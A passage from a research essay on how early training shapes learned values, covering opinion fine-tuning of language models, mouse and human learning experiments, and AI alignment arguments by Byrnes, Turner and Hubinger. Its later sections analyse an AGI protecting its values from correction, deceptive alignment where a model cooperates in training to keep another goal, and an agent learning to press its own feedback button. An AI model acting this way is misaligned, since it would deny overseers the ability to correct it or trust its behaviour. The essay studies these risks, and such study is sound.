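A second round of supervised fine-tuning worked for every version, with a final mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO preserved much more of the starting opinion. A balanced mixture left models close to where they began, and a model with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing answers. When the final stage followed both fine-tuning and another method, some models didn't reach equal agreement with any mixture:

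| Training path | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO | 3 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

These results broadly agree with those of Bhatia and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning set opinions very effectively, and preference optimisation could change them if the new data clearly favoured another view. A lack of variety in the model's own answers is a more likely reason why opinions resisted GRPO than a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The penalty cannot explain the resistance, because Liu and colleagues set it to zero.

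The longer paths also included more early training on the original opinions. Every stage before the last used the starting mixture, so the models in the table had two stages of it, while those that went directly from fine-tuning to a final stage had one. Some of the greater resistance of the models in the table may come from this extra training, as it does in the counting learner, rather than from the particular combination of methods.

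### Old opinions beneath new ones

A model that has learned to express a new opinion can still be easy to return to its old one. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that had favoured the same party throughout training with models that had switched parties. They fine-tuned each model on 40 examples of the opposing party's answers and counted how many of its answers to other questions switched to that party's position.

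Among models with three stages of training, 25% to 28% of answers changed sides if the model had always favoured the same party, compared with 62% to 83% if it had switched parties. For models with two stages, the figures were 20% to 26% and 35% to 37%. The models that had switched were moving back towards their first opinion, which suggests that later training had covered up that opinion without completely erasing it.

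When Liu and colleagues prompted the models to ignore the question and give the opposing party's answer, those that had switched parties changed at most 6% of their answers. Models that had gone from neutral to favouring Democrats changed 39% to 54%. The groups may also have differed in how strong their final preferences were, so training history may not fully explain the gap. Still, a model that resists persuasion by users may be much less stable under further training.

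### What later training leaves out

Liu and colleagues trained on half of their survey questions and used the other half to test how far the new opinions spread. The opinions did spread to the other questions, but much more weakly. With the party data, Llama's agreement score ended an average of 36 percentage points from neutral on the trained questions and 19 points on the others. With data on education groups, the figures were 37 and 9.

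Leaving a situation out of later training therefore may not protect earlier values. Brown and Young's maze agent kept its preference for blue through a stage with nothing blue in it, but Brennan and colleagues' networks without replay reversed their behaviour in situations they had not yet revisited. How far the effects of new training spread depends on which situations the network treats as similar.

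Later data can also carry old values even if it contains no explicit opinions. Liu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets, including school-level mathematics problems. They then trained smaller models on those answers. In every comparison, the smaller model's opinions leaned towards those of the model whose answers it was trained on.

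Neither study of language models mixed examples from earlier stages back into later ones, so it is unknown whether replay would protect opinions as well as it protected the small networks' values. Brennan and colleagues have proposed testing this by training a language model in the human environment and the sandbox in both orders, with and without its full history, and varying the length of each stage.

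## Mice and people who learn the same task differently

Studies of animals and people compare individuals who already differed when training began, because experimenters can't give identical copies of one learner different histories. Experimenters can, however, use the same rule to reward every learner with water, points or money. Learners can still develop different habits of choice under the same rule, and their first experiences sometimes predict which habit they develop.

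### Turning a wheel for water

Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice on a simple visual decision task that stayed the same throughout training. Each mouse faced a screen, with its head fixed in place and its front paws on a wheel. A striped patch (a grating) appeared on the left or right, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning the wheel to bring the grating to the centre. On some trials the screen stayed blank, and turning the wheel either way earned water half the time.

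Thirty mice reached 70% accuracy, with a median of 19 days and about 3,400 trials. In the first days they ignored the position of the grating, and many favoured one side. Later they began to use the gratings, but not all in the same way. Some learned what to do for each grating. Others learned about only one of them and made the opposite turn whenever it was absent. Most mice lay somewhere on a continuum between these strategies:

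| Strategy | Left grating | Right grating | Blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Left, because of the left grating | Right, because of the right grating | Either way |
| Right-associating | Left, because the right grating is absent | Right, because of the right grating | Mostly left |
| Left-associating | Left, because of the left grating | Right, because the left grating is absent | Mostly right |

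The screen never showed more than one grating at a time, so a mouse with a one-sided strategy can respond correctly on every grating trial. One-sided and balanced mice reached similar accuracy but behaved differently on blank trials, where the reward rule favours neither turn. If both gratings appeared at once, a right-associating mouse would presumably turn right and a left-associating mouse would turn left. The mice therefore resemble the maze agents that found a yellow line through either the red or the green channel.

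### From an early bias to a later strategy

A mouse's bias towards left or right turns on days 4 to 8 predicted its strategy in the last five days of training, often weeks later. Mice tended to learn about the grating on the side they had favoured.

The strongly one-sided mice also reversed their bias. A mouse that began by turning right learned to turn left whenever the right grating was absent, so it turned left on blank trials. Its early preference had determined what it learned, but someone who watched only the blank trials might conclude that training had erased that preference.

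To find the source of the bias, Liebana and colleagues fitted a simple value-learning model to each mouse's choices from the first five days. The best explanation combined a fixed tendency, such as handedness, with the mouse's history of rewards for left and right turns. That history depends partly on luck, since the order of the gratings and the rewards on blank trials were random. It also depends on the mouse's own choices, because a mouse that mostly turns right gets most of its rewards for right turns. At first, the mice's pupil and licking responses were similar for both gratings, so the bias probably did not come from seeing one side better.

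### Dopamine and water have different effects

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Many neuroscientists interpret this release as signaling a reward prediction error, the gap between actual and expected reward. This error has the same role as the bracketed term in the Q-learning update.

In 20 of the mice, Liebana and colleagues measured dopamine release in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps link situations with actions. At first the water triggered most of the release. As the mice learned, the gratings began to trigger it too, and the response to water shrank. In one-sided mice, only the grating they used triggered a strong release, even on days when they were equally accurate on both sides. The signal therefore reflected each mouse's strategy and not simply its chance of getting water.

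Two manipulations tested what the signal does:

- In five mice, Liebana and colleagues suppressed dopamine release in this region throughout training. Their accuracy stayed near 50%. They still developed a side bias and faster responses, so those early changes do not seem to need this signal.
- In trained one-sided mice, they triggered dopamine release after wrong turns. The mice then made more mistakes with the grating they used, but their choices on other trials hardly changed. Water after wrong turns affected choices on every type of trial, and had its largest effect on the side the mice had not learned about.

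These experiments show that dopamine in this region affects how mice learn to use the gratings, but not that it determines which grating a mouse learns about first.

### How a small bias grows in a deep network

Liebana and colleagues reproduced the mice's behaviour with a small neural network. It has three inputs, one for each grating and a constant one for everything that stays the same between trials. Each input passes through one adjustable weight to a middle layer, then through further weights to two outputs, which estimate the value of turning left and right.

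A network with a right bias first links the constant input with turning right, so it turns right on most trials. Because it keeps turning right, it learns that right turns are rewarded when the right grating is present. It then relies less on the constant input and starts turning left when the right grating is absent. These left turns are also rewarded, so the network becomes right-associating. It learns about the left grating only later.

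The two layers of weights matter because they multiply. If a single path has weights a and b, its learned value is ab, and here the true value is 1. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a path with small weights learns slowly and a slight head start grows. If two such paths start with values of 0.04 and 0.01, and the two weights within each path are equal, the second has reached only 0.20 when the first reaches 0.50. With a single layer of weights, the second would be at 0.48. Both paths eventually approach 1, but their values stay uneven for a long time in the deep network. Liebana and colleagues found that a version of their model with only one trainable layer produced no strongly one-sided learners.

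In the model, one-sided strategies correspond to saddle points, which are settings of the weights where learning almost stops but can still continue. Learning eventually ends at the balanced strategy, whereas the inferior policy in Young and Sutton's example sustained itself indefinitely. If the model is right, one-sided mice would become balanced with enough training, though this might take longer than any experiment has lasted. The model also accounts for the ten mice that failed to learn, since some simulations stayed near an earlier saddle point.

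The simulated networks' initial weights for left and right differed only by tiny random amounts, so chance in the trials and choices was enough to produce strong biases. That makes experience a plausible cause of the split in mice, but Liebana and colleagues built the model to match the mice, fitting its starting weights to their data. Some other patterns of connections did not reproduce the results. One version, with a fully connected visual pathway and negative weights allowed, produced only balanced learners.

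### Brain responses before the first reward

Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues looked for differences between mice that existed before training (*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, 2024). They studied 22 mice on a similar task, again without an easier introductory version. Many of these mice also learned faster about one side than the other, and their initial side bias predicted which side.

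Before training, 18 of the mice had a session in which gratings appeared but the wheel was locked and there was no water. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine neurons where they connect to three regions of the striatum. In the dorsomedial striatum, these neurons already responded to gratings on the opposite side of the body. Mice with stronger responses later learned to rely more on gratings on that side. The responses did not predict learning on the other side or the mouse's general bias towards left or right turns.

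Pan-Vazquez and colleagues tested whether such a signal could help a mouse learn. They stimulated these neurons for a fifth of a second whenever a grating appeared on the opposite side. The experiment used 13 mice, including controls. Stimulation improved performance on that side relative to the other, and the advantage grew during early training. This supports a causal role for the signal, but the artificial stimulation may not match the natural differences between mice.

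Liebana and colleagues also recorded from the dorsomedial striatum, but they found no responses to gratings in the first days. The reason is unclear. They suggest that their gratings, which had a maximum contrast of 50% compared with 100% in the other study, may not have been noticeable enough at first. They also measured released dopamine, while Pan-Vazquez and colleagues measured activity in the neurons' terminals.

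### Experience or prior differences

Rewards in the task cannot explain the responses in the locked-wheel session, because the mice had not yet received any. The responses are evidence that the mice differed before training. But these differences were not necessarily inborn, because the mice were three to four months old when training began and earlier experience could have shaped their responses.

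Reward history and each mouse's fixed tendency both contributed to the early bias in the study by Liebana and colleagues. The contribution of reward history suggests path dependence. But the study does not establish how much of the later strategy came from each factor, because the experimenters did not assign the mice to different early histories. A mouse with a strong right paw, for example, would both turn right more often and collect more rewards for doing so.

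Researchers could run a cleaner test by pairing mice at random and giving them mirror-image sequences of trials. When one mouse saw a grating on the left, its partner would see one on the right, and the rewards for left and right turns on blank trials would be swapped. If the early sequence shapes the later strategy, partners should tend to become one-sided in opposite directions. The mice's own choices would still affect what they experienced, but random assignment would balance handedness between the two sequences.

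The task's difficulty at the start may also have contributed to the split. Liebana and colleagues note that this difficulty could explain the large biases and one-sided strategies, and they leave the effects of gradual training to future work.

### The first result of a gamble

In human experiments, a computer can assign early luck at random. Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein (2013), in *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, analysed choices by 200 students. Operant learning is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Each student played 12 games of 100 choices between two unmarked buttons. A safe button always paid the same amount, and a risky one paid either more or less, but about the same on average. The students saw only the result of the button they pressed.

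In each game, Shteingart and colleagues compared students whose first risky choice paid the high amount with those whose first risky choice paid the low amount. After a high first result, students chose the risky button on 47% of the remaining trials, compared with 31% after a low one. The groups still differed on the hundredth trial, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 22 percentage points. Psychologists call this a *primacy effect*. Unlike "primacy bias" in deep networks, the term does not imply that early experience damages later learning.

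An ordinary value-learning model, fitted to each student's choices, did not reproduce the result, because its simulated risky share was 40% after either first outcome. Shteingart and colleagues therefore proposed that the first outcome of an option replaces the learner's initial value for it, and that later outcomes adjust the value step by step, as in Q-learning. With this change, the simulated shares were 47% and 32%, almost the same as the students'. The model also assumes that people start out very optimistic about untried options, which fits the finding that students switched buttons on the second trial in 84% of games.

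Resetting makes the first outcome count for more, but not permanently. When Shteingart and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to the whole group, the learning rate, or step size, was 0.4. At that rate, the first outcome keeps 60% of its weight after the next risky choice and 8% after five. In this version of the model, a student chooses each button at least 20% of the time, so five more risky choices would take at most about 25 trials on average. As this suggests, this version produced a much smaller primacy effect than the students showed. The version that matched them gave each student a separate learning rate, and these rates varied widely.

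Avoidance seems to explain much of the rest. When Shteingart and colleagues simulated the reset model with the unchosen button's result also visible, the gap fell from about 16 percentage points to 5. The hot stove effect cannot occur when a learner gets information about an option without choosing it. The smaller gap is a model prediction, not a result from people who saw both outcomes.

### The same odds in opposite orders

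In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) tested order more directly. Across two experiments, 382 students chose between pictures of doors to earn points. In one pair, the fixed door always gave 20 points and the risky door gave 0 or 40. In a second pair, the fixed door gave 60 and the risky door gave 40 or 80.

The students completed six blocks of 80 trials. In one experiment, the risky doors gave one group the better result 80% of the time in the first block, 50% in the second and 20% in the third. Another group had the same odds in reverse order, and a control group had even odds throughout. In the other experiment, the two risky doors had opposite odds, so one started out lucky and the other unlucky. All odds were even in the last three blocks, and Ludvig and colleagues looked for lasting differences in the final two.

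Early luck strongly affected choices in the first block, and the differences persisted into the second, when the odds were even. By the end, neither experiment showed a primacy effect. In both, the test for an overall difference between groups gave a Bayes factor below 0.01, meaning the data were more than 100 times as likely if the groups did not differ. In the first of these experiments, the group that had started with bad luck chose the low-value risky door slightly more often than the others, the opposite of what a primacy effect would predict.

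A weakness of the design is that two effects could cancel, if the good odds in block 1 raised a group's preference for risk and the bad odds in block 3 lowered it by the same amount. The even odds in block 4 would have weakened any influence of block 3, but they don't rule out cancelling. Ludvig and colleagues raise another possibility, that the sudden reversal led people to treat the later blocks as a new situation.

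### When extreme results come first

Their third experiment, with 390 people online, varied the range of results instead of the odds. People tend to give extra weight to the best and worst results they see, so they take more risks when a gamble includes the best possible result than when it includes the worst.

Ludvig and colleagues added an extra door that sometimes gave either 5 or 95 points, more extreme than any other result in the task. One group got these extreme results in the first three blocks, another got them in the next three, and a third never did. At other times, the extra door gave a moderate 45 or 55. In the last block, there was no extra door and people did not see the results of their choices. After exclusions, 372 people remained.

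In that block, the groups that encountered the extreme door late or not at all chose the risky option 22 percentage points more often in the high-value pair than in the low-value pair. The gap was 10 points in the group that encountered the extreme door first. The group that encountered it late behaved like the group that never did, so adding the extreme door later had no visible effect.

The statistical support is weaker than this pattern suggests. The overall test of whether the gap differed among the three groups was not significant (p = 0.12). The planned comparisons gave one-sided p-values of 0.035 and 0.044, which would be about 0.07 and 0.09 in two-sided tests. The clearest evidence comes from the low-value pair alone, where people who met the extreme door first took the risk about 12 percentage points more often than either of the other groups (two-sided p = 0.007 and 0.011). The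 high-value pair showed no difference.

Of the human results, this one still comes closest to isolating an effect of order, because two of the groups had the same extra doors for the same number of blocks but in opposite orders. A replication focused on the low-value pair would make it more convincing.

### Why the human studies disagree

The most important difference is probably how often people had to try the risky option. In the two experiments on odds, half of all trials offered only one door, so each student had to open each risky door at least ten times per block. A student with bad early luck therefore still saw the evidence that would correct a low estimate. Shteingart and colleagues' students, however, could stop pressing the risky button.

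The reset model is consistent with both findings. By the time Ludvig and colleagues began to measure lasting effects, each student had opened each risky door at least 40 times. With a learning rate of 0.4, the first outcome would have kept about a billionth of its original weight. Even with a rate of 0.05, it would have kept only about 13%.

The studies also differed in what they varied. Shteingart and colleagues compared single first results, so a student with a high first result had drawn a high payout early and had also drawn one more of them by that point. Ludvig and colleagues varied the odds over 80 trials and then balanced them. Their groups differed by 60 percentage points in the chance of a good first result from a given risky door. If a good first result raised later risk-taking by 16 points, as in the earlier study, the groups' risk-taking would differ by only about 10 points,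 and by less if the effect faded over hundreds of trials. Researchers could settle the question by running the same game with and without compulsory trials and measuring the effect of the first result in both.

*Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* (Kóbor, Kardos and colleagues, 2021) reports an intermediate result from a different task. In the first experiment, 80 people each inflated 30 virtual balloons, earning points with each pump but losing them if the balloon burst. They had good or bad luck with the first five or ten balloons. After the luck ended, those who had started badly took more risks than before and those who had started well took fewer, but the early luck still had some influence. Ten balloons of early luck did not have a reliably stronger effect than five.

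In a second experiment, 90 people had the manipulated balloons in a separate phase, then all had the same 30 balloons. People averaged 7.1 pumps after bad luck, 7.9 after neutral experience and 8.1 after good luck, with considerable variation within each group. People took more risks as the phase with the same 30 balloons went on, and Kóbor and colleagues concluded that people can overcome the influence of early luck.

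### Minutes, weeks and lifetimes

The primacy effect lasted for 100 choices, but the students in Shteingart and colleagues' experiment finished all 12 games in about 40 minutes, or little more than three minutes per game. The mouse strategies lasted for weeks, which is stronger evidence of persistence, but they concern which cue a mouse uses to get water. A mouse that relies on the right grating doesn't necessarily care about that grating in any other setting.

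To study lasting values, researchers would have to test the same individuals months later, in new situations and after contrary experience. Kóbor and colleagues describe survey research over a longer period, which found that people who had lived through large economic shocks were less likely to invest in the stock market years later, although recent experience had a stronger effect. But this research was observational, and those people also differed in age and circumstances. Twin studies of adult personality cover whole lives, but they don't vary the order of experiences either.

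### Equal payouts and internal reward

In software, an agent learns from the exact number its reward function produces. In these experiments, the rule delivers a drop of water or a number of points, and the learner's brain determines how rewarding that is. A drop of water is worth more to a thirsty mouse than to one that has just drunk. Turning in one direction may also take more effort. On a blank trial, either turn yields half a drop on average. If the extra effort of turning left offsets a tenth of a drop, a left turn is worth 0.4 drops and a right turn 0.5, so the mouse would prefer to turn right even if it had learned the average yields perfectly.

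Two mice can therefore have the same task reward but different internal reward functions, so different habits do not prove that one reward function has led to two sets of values. Liebana and colleagues also found that water and dopamine stimulation changed behaviour in different ways. Their model needed separate error signals for different connections to reproduce this, so a single number may be a poor description of what a brain learns from.

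Random assignment removes part of this problem because people who like risk were equally likely to get a high or low first result. Existing differences in taste for risk therefore cannot easily explain the average gap that Shteingart and colleagues found. But a bad first result might make later losses feel worse, which would change the internal reward. Researchers can't use choices alone to distinguish that from a change in the learner's estimate of what the risky button pays.

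## What reward code can predict about a brain-like AGI

Engineers would have to write the reward function for a *brain-like AGI*, whereas nobody can rewrite the one in a mouse or a person. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical AI that could learn to do almost anything a person can, such as founding and running a company. A brain-like one would start with a built-in reward function and learn its values during its lifetime, as many researchers think brains do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wants to find a reward function that would make such a system care about people. How much that would help depends on how much the reward code determines what the system comes to value.

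### How a brain-like AGI would learn its values

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that the genome specifies. The fixed part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the reward, such as pain from an injury or pleasure from eating when hungry. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, part of an introductory series that he revised in 2024, he explains how the learning part could acquire a value function. A predictor estimates how good the current plan will turn out, and the fixed circuits usually use its estimate. When they have direct evidence, they override the estimate, and the error trains the predictor.

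Suppose someone feels cold downstairs and thinks of fetching a sweater. No reward arrives during the 30 seconds on the stairs, so the predictor's favourable guess has to keep the person walking. The pleasure of putting on the sweater then overrides the guess and corrects it if it was wrong.

What the predictor learns also depends on which quantity it predicts. Suppose one activity gives a reward of 1 per second for 40 seconds, and another gives 1.5 per second for 20 seconds. In AI textbooks, value is usually the total future reward, so without discounting the first activity has the higher value, 40 versus 30. Byrnes suspects that brains predict something closer to the next reward signal, in which case the second has the higher value, 1.5 versus 1. He points out that people don't remember a stubbed toe as twice as bad if it hurt for twice as long.

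Byrnes doesn't think this choice matters much for his overall account. But two AGIs with the same reward code could rank these activities differently even after unlimited training, so anyone predicting their values would need to know the learning rule too.

### What Byrnes claims for reward code

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that reward functions are a tiny part of an agent's source code but have a massive influence on what it does. In his example, a game-playing agent like AlphaZero gets +1 for winning at Reversi and −1 for losing, so training makes it better at winning. If the programmer swaps the two numbers, it becomes just as good at losing.

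Reversi is a favourable case for this argument because every game ends in a result, so the agent constantly receives the relevant reward. An AGI could go for years without encountering some of the things its code would reward.

Byrnes accepts that an agent's goals depend on its training environment as well as its reward function. But he thinks that no environment can make up for a bad enough reward function, and that every reward function in the current literature is that bad for an AGI. A better one would still need a suitable environment, and designers would have to develop the two together. The AGI would go on learning in the real world, which designers could not control, and this is one reason he emphasizes the reward code so much.

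He doesn't claim to know what the right code is. A reward function can respond only to lies that someone detects, for instance, so a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying produce the same program, even though a programmer might consider the first and reject the second.

In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes asks which reward functions, if any, would avoid producing ruthless agents. He suggests studying human social instincts, since they seem to show that such reward functions exist. But copying these instincts might not be enough. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers the possibility that an AGI would care about the wrong set of beings, or that its desire to achieve outcomes would eventually crowd out virtues such as honesty. Human honesty and helpfulness may also depend on a balance of power that would not exist between people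 and a superintelligence.

### Why a continual learner might converge

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) distinguishes learning facts from learning desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without changing what they want, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it makes them want to do it again. Reward keeps correcting desires in this way, so an AGI's desires should match its reward function more and more closely over time.

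The same process can erase early lessons. A young mouse may learn that a certain smell comes before cheese, but if cheese stops following the smell, the mouse will usually unlearn the association. Byrnes concludes that an animal's behaviour depends mostly on its reward function and its current environment, and much less on what it learned when young.

This is an empirical claim about what happens in an ordinary lifetime, unlike the convergence theorem for Q-learning. *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* argues that as people change jobs, move house and fall in love, they try many ways of thinking and behaving, at least briefly. These changes have much the same effect as random exploration in the two-option learner. The paper also cites large cultural shifts, such as the growth in American support for gay marriage, as evidence that adults can change attitudes they learned as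 children.

Byrnes allows for exceptions, including regional accents and some childhood phobias. His account of exposure therapy suggests why a phobia might last. The therapist David Burns was afraid of heights at school until a teacher had him stand at the top of a ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly disappeared. Byrnes speculates that fixed circuits in Burns's brainstem eventually overrode the fear, which corrected the predictor. But someone afraid of heights would normally climb down, or never go up, and so would miss the correction.

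A reader of Byrnes's essay similarly objected that even if a person could in principle move from one set of habits to any other, the change might take longer than a lifetime.

If an AGI's desires converged completely on its reward function, the code would predict its values well, but Byrnes would find those values alarming. When human approval is part of the reward, an AGI could earn more by forcing people to approve than by helping them. The closer its desires came to the reward function, the more it would want to exploit such loopholes.

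### What twins show about upbringing

Byrnes's main evidence for continual learning in people comes from studies of twins and adopted children. Researchers divide the variation in a trait into a share due to genes (A), a share due to the environment that siblings have in common (C), and the rest (E). Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest model, the correlations between twins are therefore

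identical twins: A + C  
fraternal twins: A/2 + C

If a trait has a correlation of 0.5 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins, genes (A) account for half of its variation, shared environment (C) for none, and everything else (E) for the other half. Byrnes reports in *Heritability* that results for adults in developed countries are often close to this, and that C is near zero for adult personality. Children who grow up in the same home therefore do not end up with noticeably more similar personalities than their genes would predict. A large and consistent effect of childhood family life on adult personality would show up in C.

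The low value of C is less informative about individual experience. Two siblings in the same home can have different friends, illnesses and luck, or similar experiences in a different order. All of this goes into E, along with measurement error and biological differences. Studies of measurable differences between siblings, such as how their parents or friends treated them, have generally found no lasting effects distinguishable from zero. But an experience that made some children more anxious and others less so could have a large effect on individuals and still average out to zero.

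The figures for identical twins also show that a shared starting point leaves much of personality undetermined. With a correlation of 0.5, knowing one twin's score reduces the typical error in predicting the other's by only about 13%, even when they grew up together. Some of the remaining error comes from the test itself, so the twins' true personalities are more alike than their scores suggest.

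The studies also compare a narrow range of environments. Most exclude severe poverty, and Byrnes sets aside cases of abuse and neglect. He agrees that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela living among the Yanomami people of the Amazon would probably have had quite different goals. The environments developers could choose for an AGI may differ much more than two homes in the same country do.

Personality scores also measure traits that are much broader than values. Two people can be equally anxious or outgoing but support opposing causes, just as two equally capable maze agents can head for different colours. So even if C is zero for extroversion, upbringing could still affect which causes a person supports.

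Genes also shape more than the reward function. One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that a person who is born small has more reason to fear physical danger, and could learn from experience to be more anxious. So a shared reward function may not be the only reason identical twins have similar personalities. The twin method can also underestimate the effect of shared environment (C) when genes interact. Byrnes acknowledges this, but notes that adoption studies avoid the problem and often find a low C as well.

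Parents are a poor comparison for AI designers. Byrnes attributes parents' weak influence on their children partly to how little of a child's reward they control. They might praise a child a few times a day, while the child could find defiant thoughts rewarding thousands of times a day, and praise may not feel rewarding at all. An AGI's designers would write its reward function, so they could have much more influence over its early values than parents have over a child's.

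### Agents that avoid correction

Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*, avoiding an experience because it would change what one wants. An AGI could do the same if it understood how its own learning worked.

Unlike the two-option learner, an AGI could predict the reward correctly and still refuse to pursue it. In Byrnes's account, an agent uses its current desires to judge a plan, and direct experience changes those desires much more than hearsay does. He says he knows that cocaine would give him intense feelings, but he has never taken it, and the thought of taking it doesn't attract him.

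Suppose a man is leading a campaign for nuclear disarmament, and someone offers him a retreat that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. Continuing the campaign would bring progress that he values at 10. The retreat would bring pleasure worth 50, but he would lose interest in the campaign and make no more progress. He would go if he chose by future pleasure, but he chooses by what he wants now, which is disarmament. By that measure the campaign is worth 10 and the retreat 0, so he declines the offer.

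He isn't mistaken about the retreat, so more accurate information would not change his decision. An AGI with goals for the distant future would have the same reason to protect them. It could avoid certain experiences, or change its own code so that reward no longer altered its desires.

Byrnes considers it a very strong default, but not a certainty, that an AGI will prevent changes to its values. People often welcome changes in their values as they get older and may see this as becoming wiser. An AGI might also have desires that lead it to accept such changes, or it might want to prevent them and fail. Whether prevention would be good depends on whether it preserves a goal the AGI's designers like or one they are trying to remove.

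### Turner's argument and the diamond proposal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking and behaviour led to it, and that the agent need not come to want the reward itself. Suppose an agent gets a reward for eating pizza. Turner would call it a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably preferred reward without pizza to pizza without reward, whereas an agent with the opposite preference would want pizza.

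If Turner is right, an observer can predict from reward code which events will strengthen an agent's behaviour, but not which part of those events the agent will come to value. That also depends on what the agent was doing and noticing when the reward arrived, so different early experiences could lead to different goals.

In 2023, Turner added a note saying that the post concerns policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the world, such as PPO and REINFORCE. A brain-like AGI would use such a model to plan, and reward would keep correcting its value function, so the argument doesn't carry over directly. Byrnes supports the weaker claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. If engineers built an agent that explicitly searched for the plan with the most reward, reward could reasonably be called its target.

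Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) proposes using this dependence on early training to give an AI a lasting desire for diamonds. Early training instils the desire, and the AI later protects it from change. Byrnes cites the proposal as an example of an AGI preventing changes to its desires, with good results.

The plan depends heavily on timing. The AI has to want diamonds before it becomes able to resist training, or it may protect a cruder desire, such as a desire for shiny things, just as firmly. It also has to start protecting its desire for diamonds before further training teaches it to exploit flaws in the reward.

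Byrnes objects to this general approach because an agent's old desire may not clearly apply to new ideas. As the AI learns more about the world, it might encounter things that only partly fit its idea of a diamond. If reward no longer changes its desires, it gets no further guidance on whether those things should count as diamonds. He once proposed a similar approach in which engineers would find the concept of human flourishing inside an AGI, make it a very strong desire and then limit further changes. He has become more pessimistic about that idea since 2023.

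Designers could also let reward change some desires only in certain situations. Byrnes thinks human compassion works partly like this. In his account, people learn to recognise others' feelings when someone is physically present, and this learning pauses when nobody is there. Compassion can still affect their decisions then, but they do not unlearn it every time they benefit from harming someone out of sight. To predict the values of an AGI with a similar mechanism, an observer would have to know both what it was rewarded for and when its desires could change.

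### Hubinger's two cases

Hubinger considers what could happen when an AI understands its training well enough to exploit it. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, asks how likely an AI is to behave well in training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. He assumes that the training tasks are so demanding that a successful model has to understand what its trainers want. Three kinds of model could then perform perfectly:

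- One has the trainers' goal as its own.
- One wants to do whatever the trainers want, and uses its knowledge to work out what that is.
- One has another long-term goal and cooperates so that training won't change it.

Agents with different values can behave the same way in training and earn the same reward, so the reward code cannot determine which of these agents the trainers will get.

If path dependence is high, the answer depends on the order in which the model learns things. The model begins with a rough goal, such as moving right instead of reaching the coin. Training would produce the first kind of model only if it perfected this goal before the model discovered that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for complex goals, because training would improve the model's goal and its knowledge at the same time.

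Once the model understands its training, it could perform better if training replaced its rough goal with a reference to what the trainers want. It could also perform better if training kept the rough goal but extended it into the future, which would give the model a reason to cooperate for now. Hubinger expects the second change to be easier for training to make. The model would then perform perfectly, so training would have little further effect on its goal.

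If path dependence is low, this order makes no difference, and training tends towards the simplest model that fits the data. Hubinger argues that this also favours deception. An exact copy of the trainers' goal is complicated, and a reference to it is simpler, but a deceptive model's own goal can be very simple, because almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to cooperate. A deceptive model needs extra steps of reasoning, so a training method that strongly favoured fast computation could work against deception, but Hubinger doubts that such a method would be competitive.

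He leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers deception the likely result either way. If path dependence is high, it would help to know when a model acquired its goal and when it learned about its training, and developers might benefit from delaying the point at which the model learns this. If path dependence is low, the delay would have little lasting effect, and the data and the general tendencies of the training method would matter more.

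Byrnes's continual learner converges on its reward function, while Hubinger's low path-dependence model converges on the simplest goal that fits its training, which may not be the one its designers intended.

Robert Kirk, one of the essay's readers, questioned both routes to deception. He argued that turning a short-term goal into a long-term one may not be easy, because the model would first need to be able to plan that far ahead. He also argued that a deceptive model has to represent the training objective to cooperate with it. If that representation already exists, an honest model could refer to it just as easily, so the deceptive model may not be simpler.

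### Predicting the values of one AGI

A simplified example shows what each piece of information adds to a prediction. Suppose an AGI manages an office. Each day it can either do its work for a reward of 1 or press its own feedback button for a reward of 5. The programmers did not intend the second option.

Someone who knows only the reward code can tell that the button gives more reward than the other option. They can predict that if the AGI tries both often enough, it will come to value the button at about 5 and the other option at about 1. They can also predict that it will then press the button every day, but not whether it will ever try the button in the first place.

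Knowing the learning algorithm makes the prediction more precise. Suppose the AGI's estimates for both options start at 0 and move halfway towards the reward after each experience. It starts by working, and after that it chooses the option with the higher estimate. Its estimate for work can't rise above 1, but a single press raises its estimate for the button to 2.5. So if it ever presses the button, even by accident, it will press it every day from then on.

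The environment determines when that is likely to happen. If the button is within reach and the AGI has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident each day, about half of such AGIs will have pressed it within 69 days and 95% within 300. None will if the button is out of reach. The environment also affects what the AGI learns to value about its work. If every finished task produces a satisfied customer, the AGI could come to value finishing tasks or satisfying customers. Training records would help narrow the possibilities, just as the list of past goals helped predict the maze agents' preferences.

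The order of training matters once the AGI can protect its values. Suppose training has two 100-day stages. The button is within reach in one stage and out of reach in the other, during which the AGI learns how reward changes its desires. After learning this, an AGI that values its work tries not to press the button, while one that already values the button keeps pressing it. The button stays within reach for ten years after training. The table shows the share of AGIs that come to value the button, for two probabilities of an accidental press after the AGI has learned how reward affects it.

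| Order of stages | Daily chance of an accident after the lesson | End of training | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button, then lesson | 0.1% | 63% | 99% |
| Lesson, then button | 0.1% | 10% | 98% |
| Button, then lesson | 0.001% | 63% | 65% |
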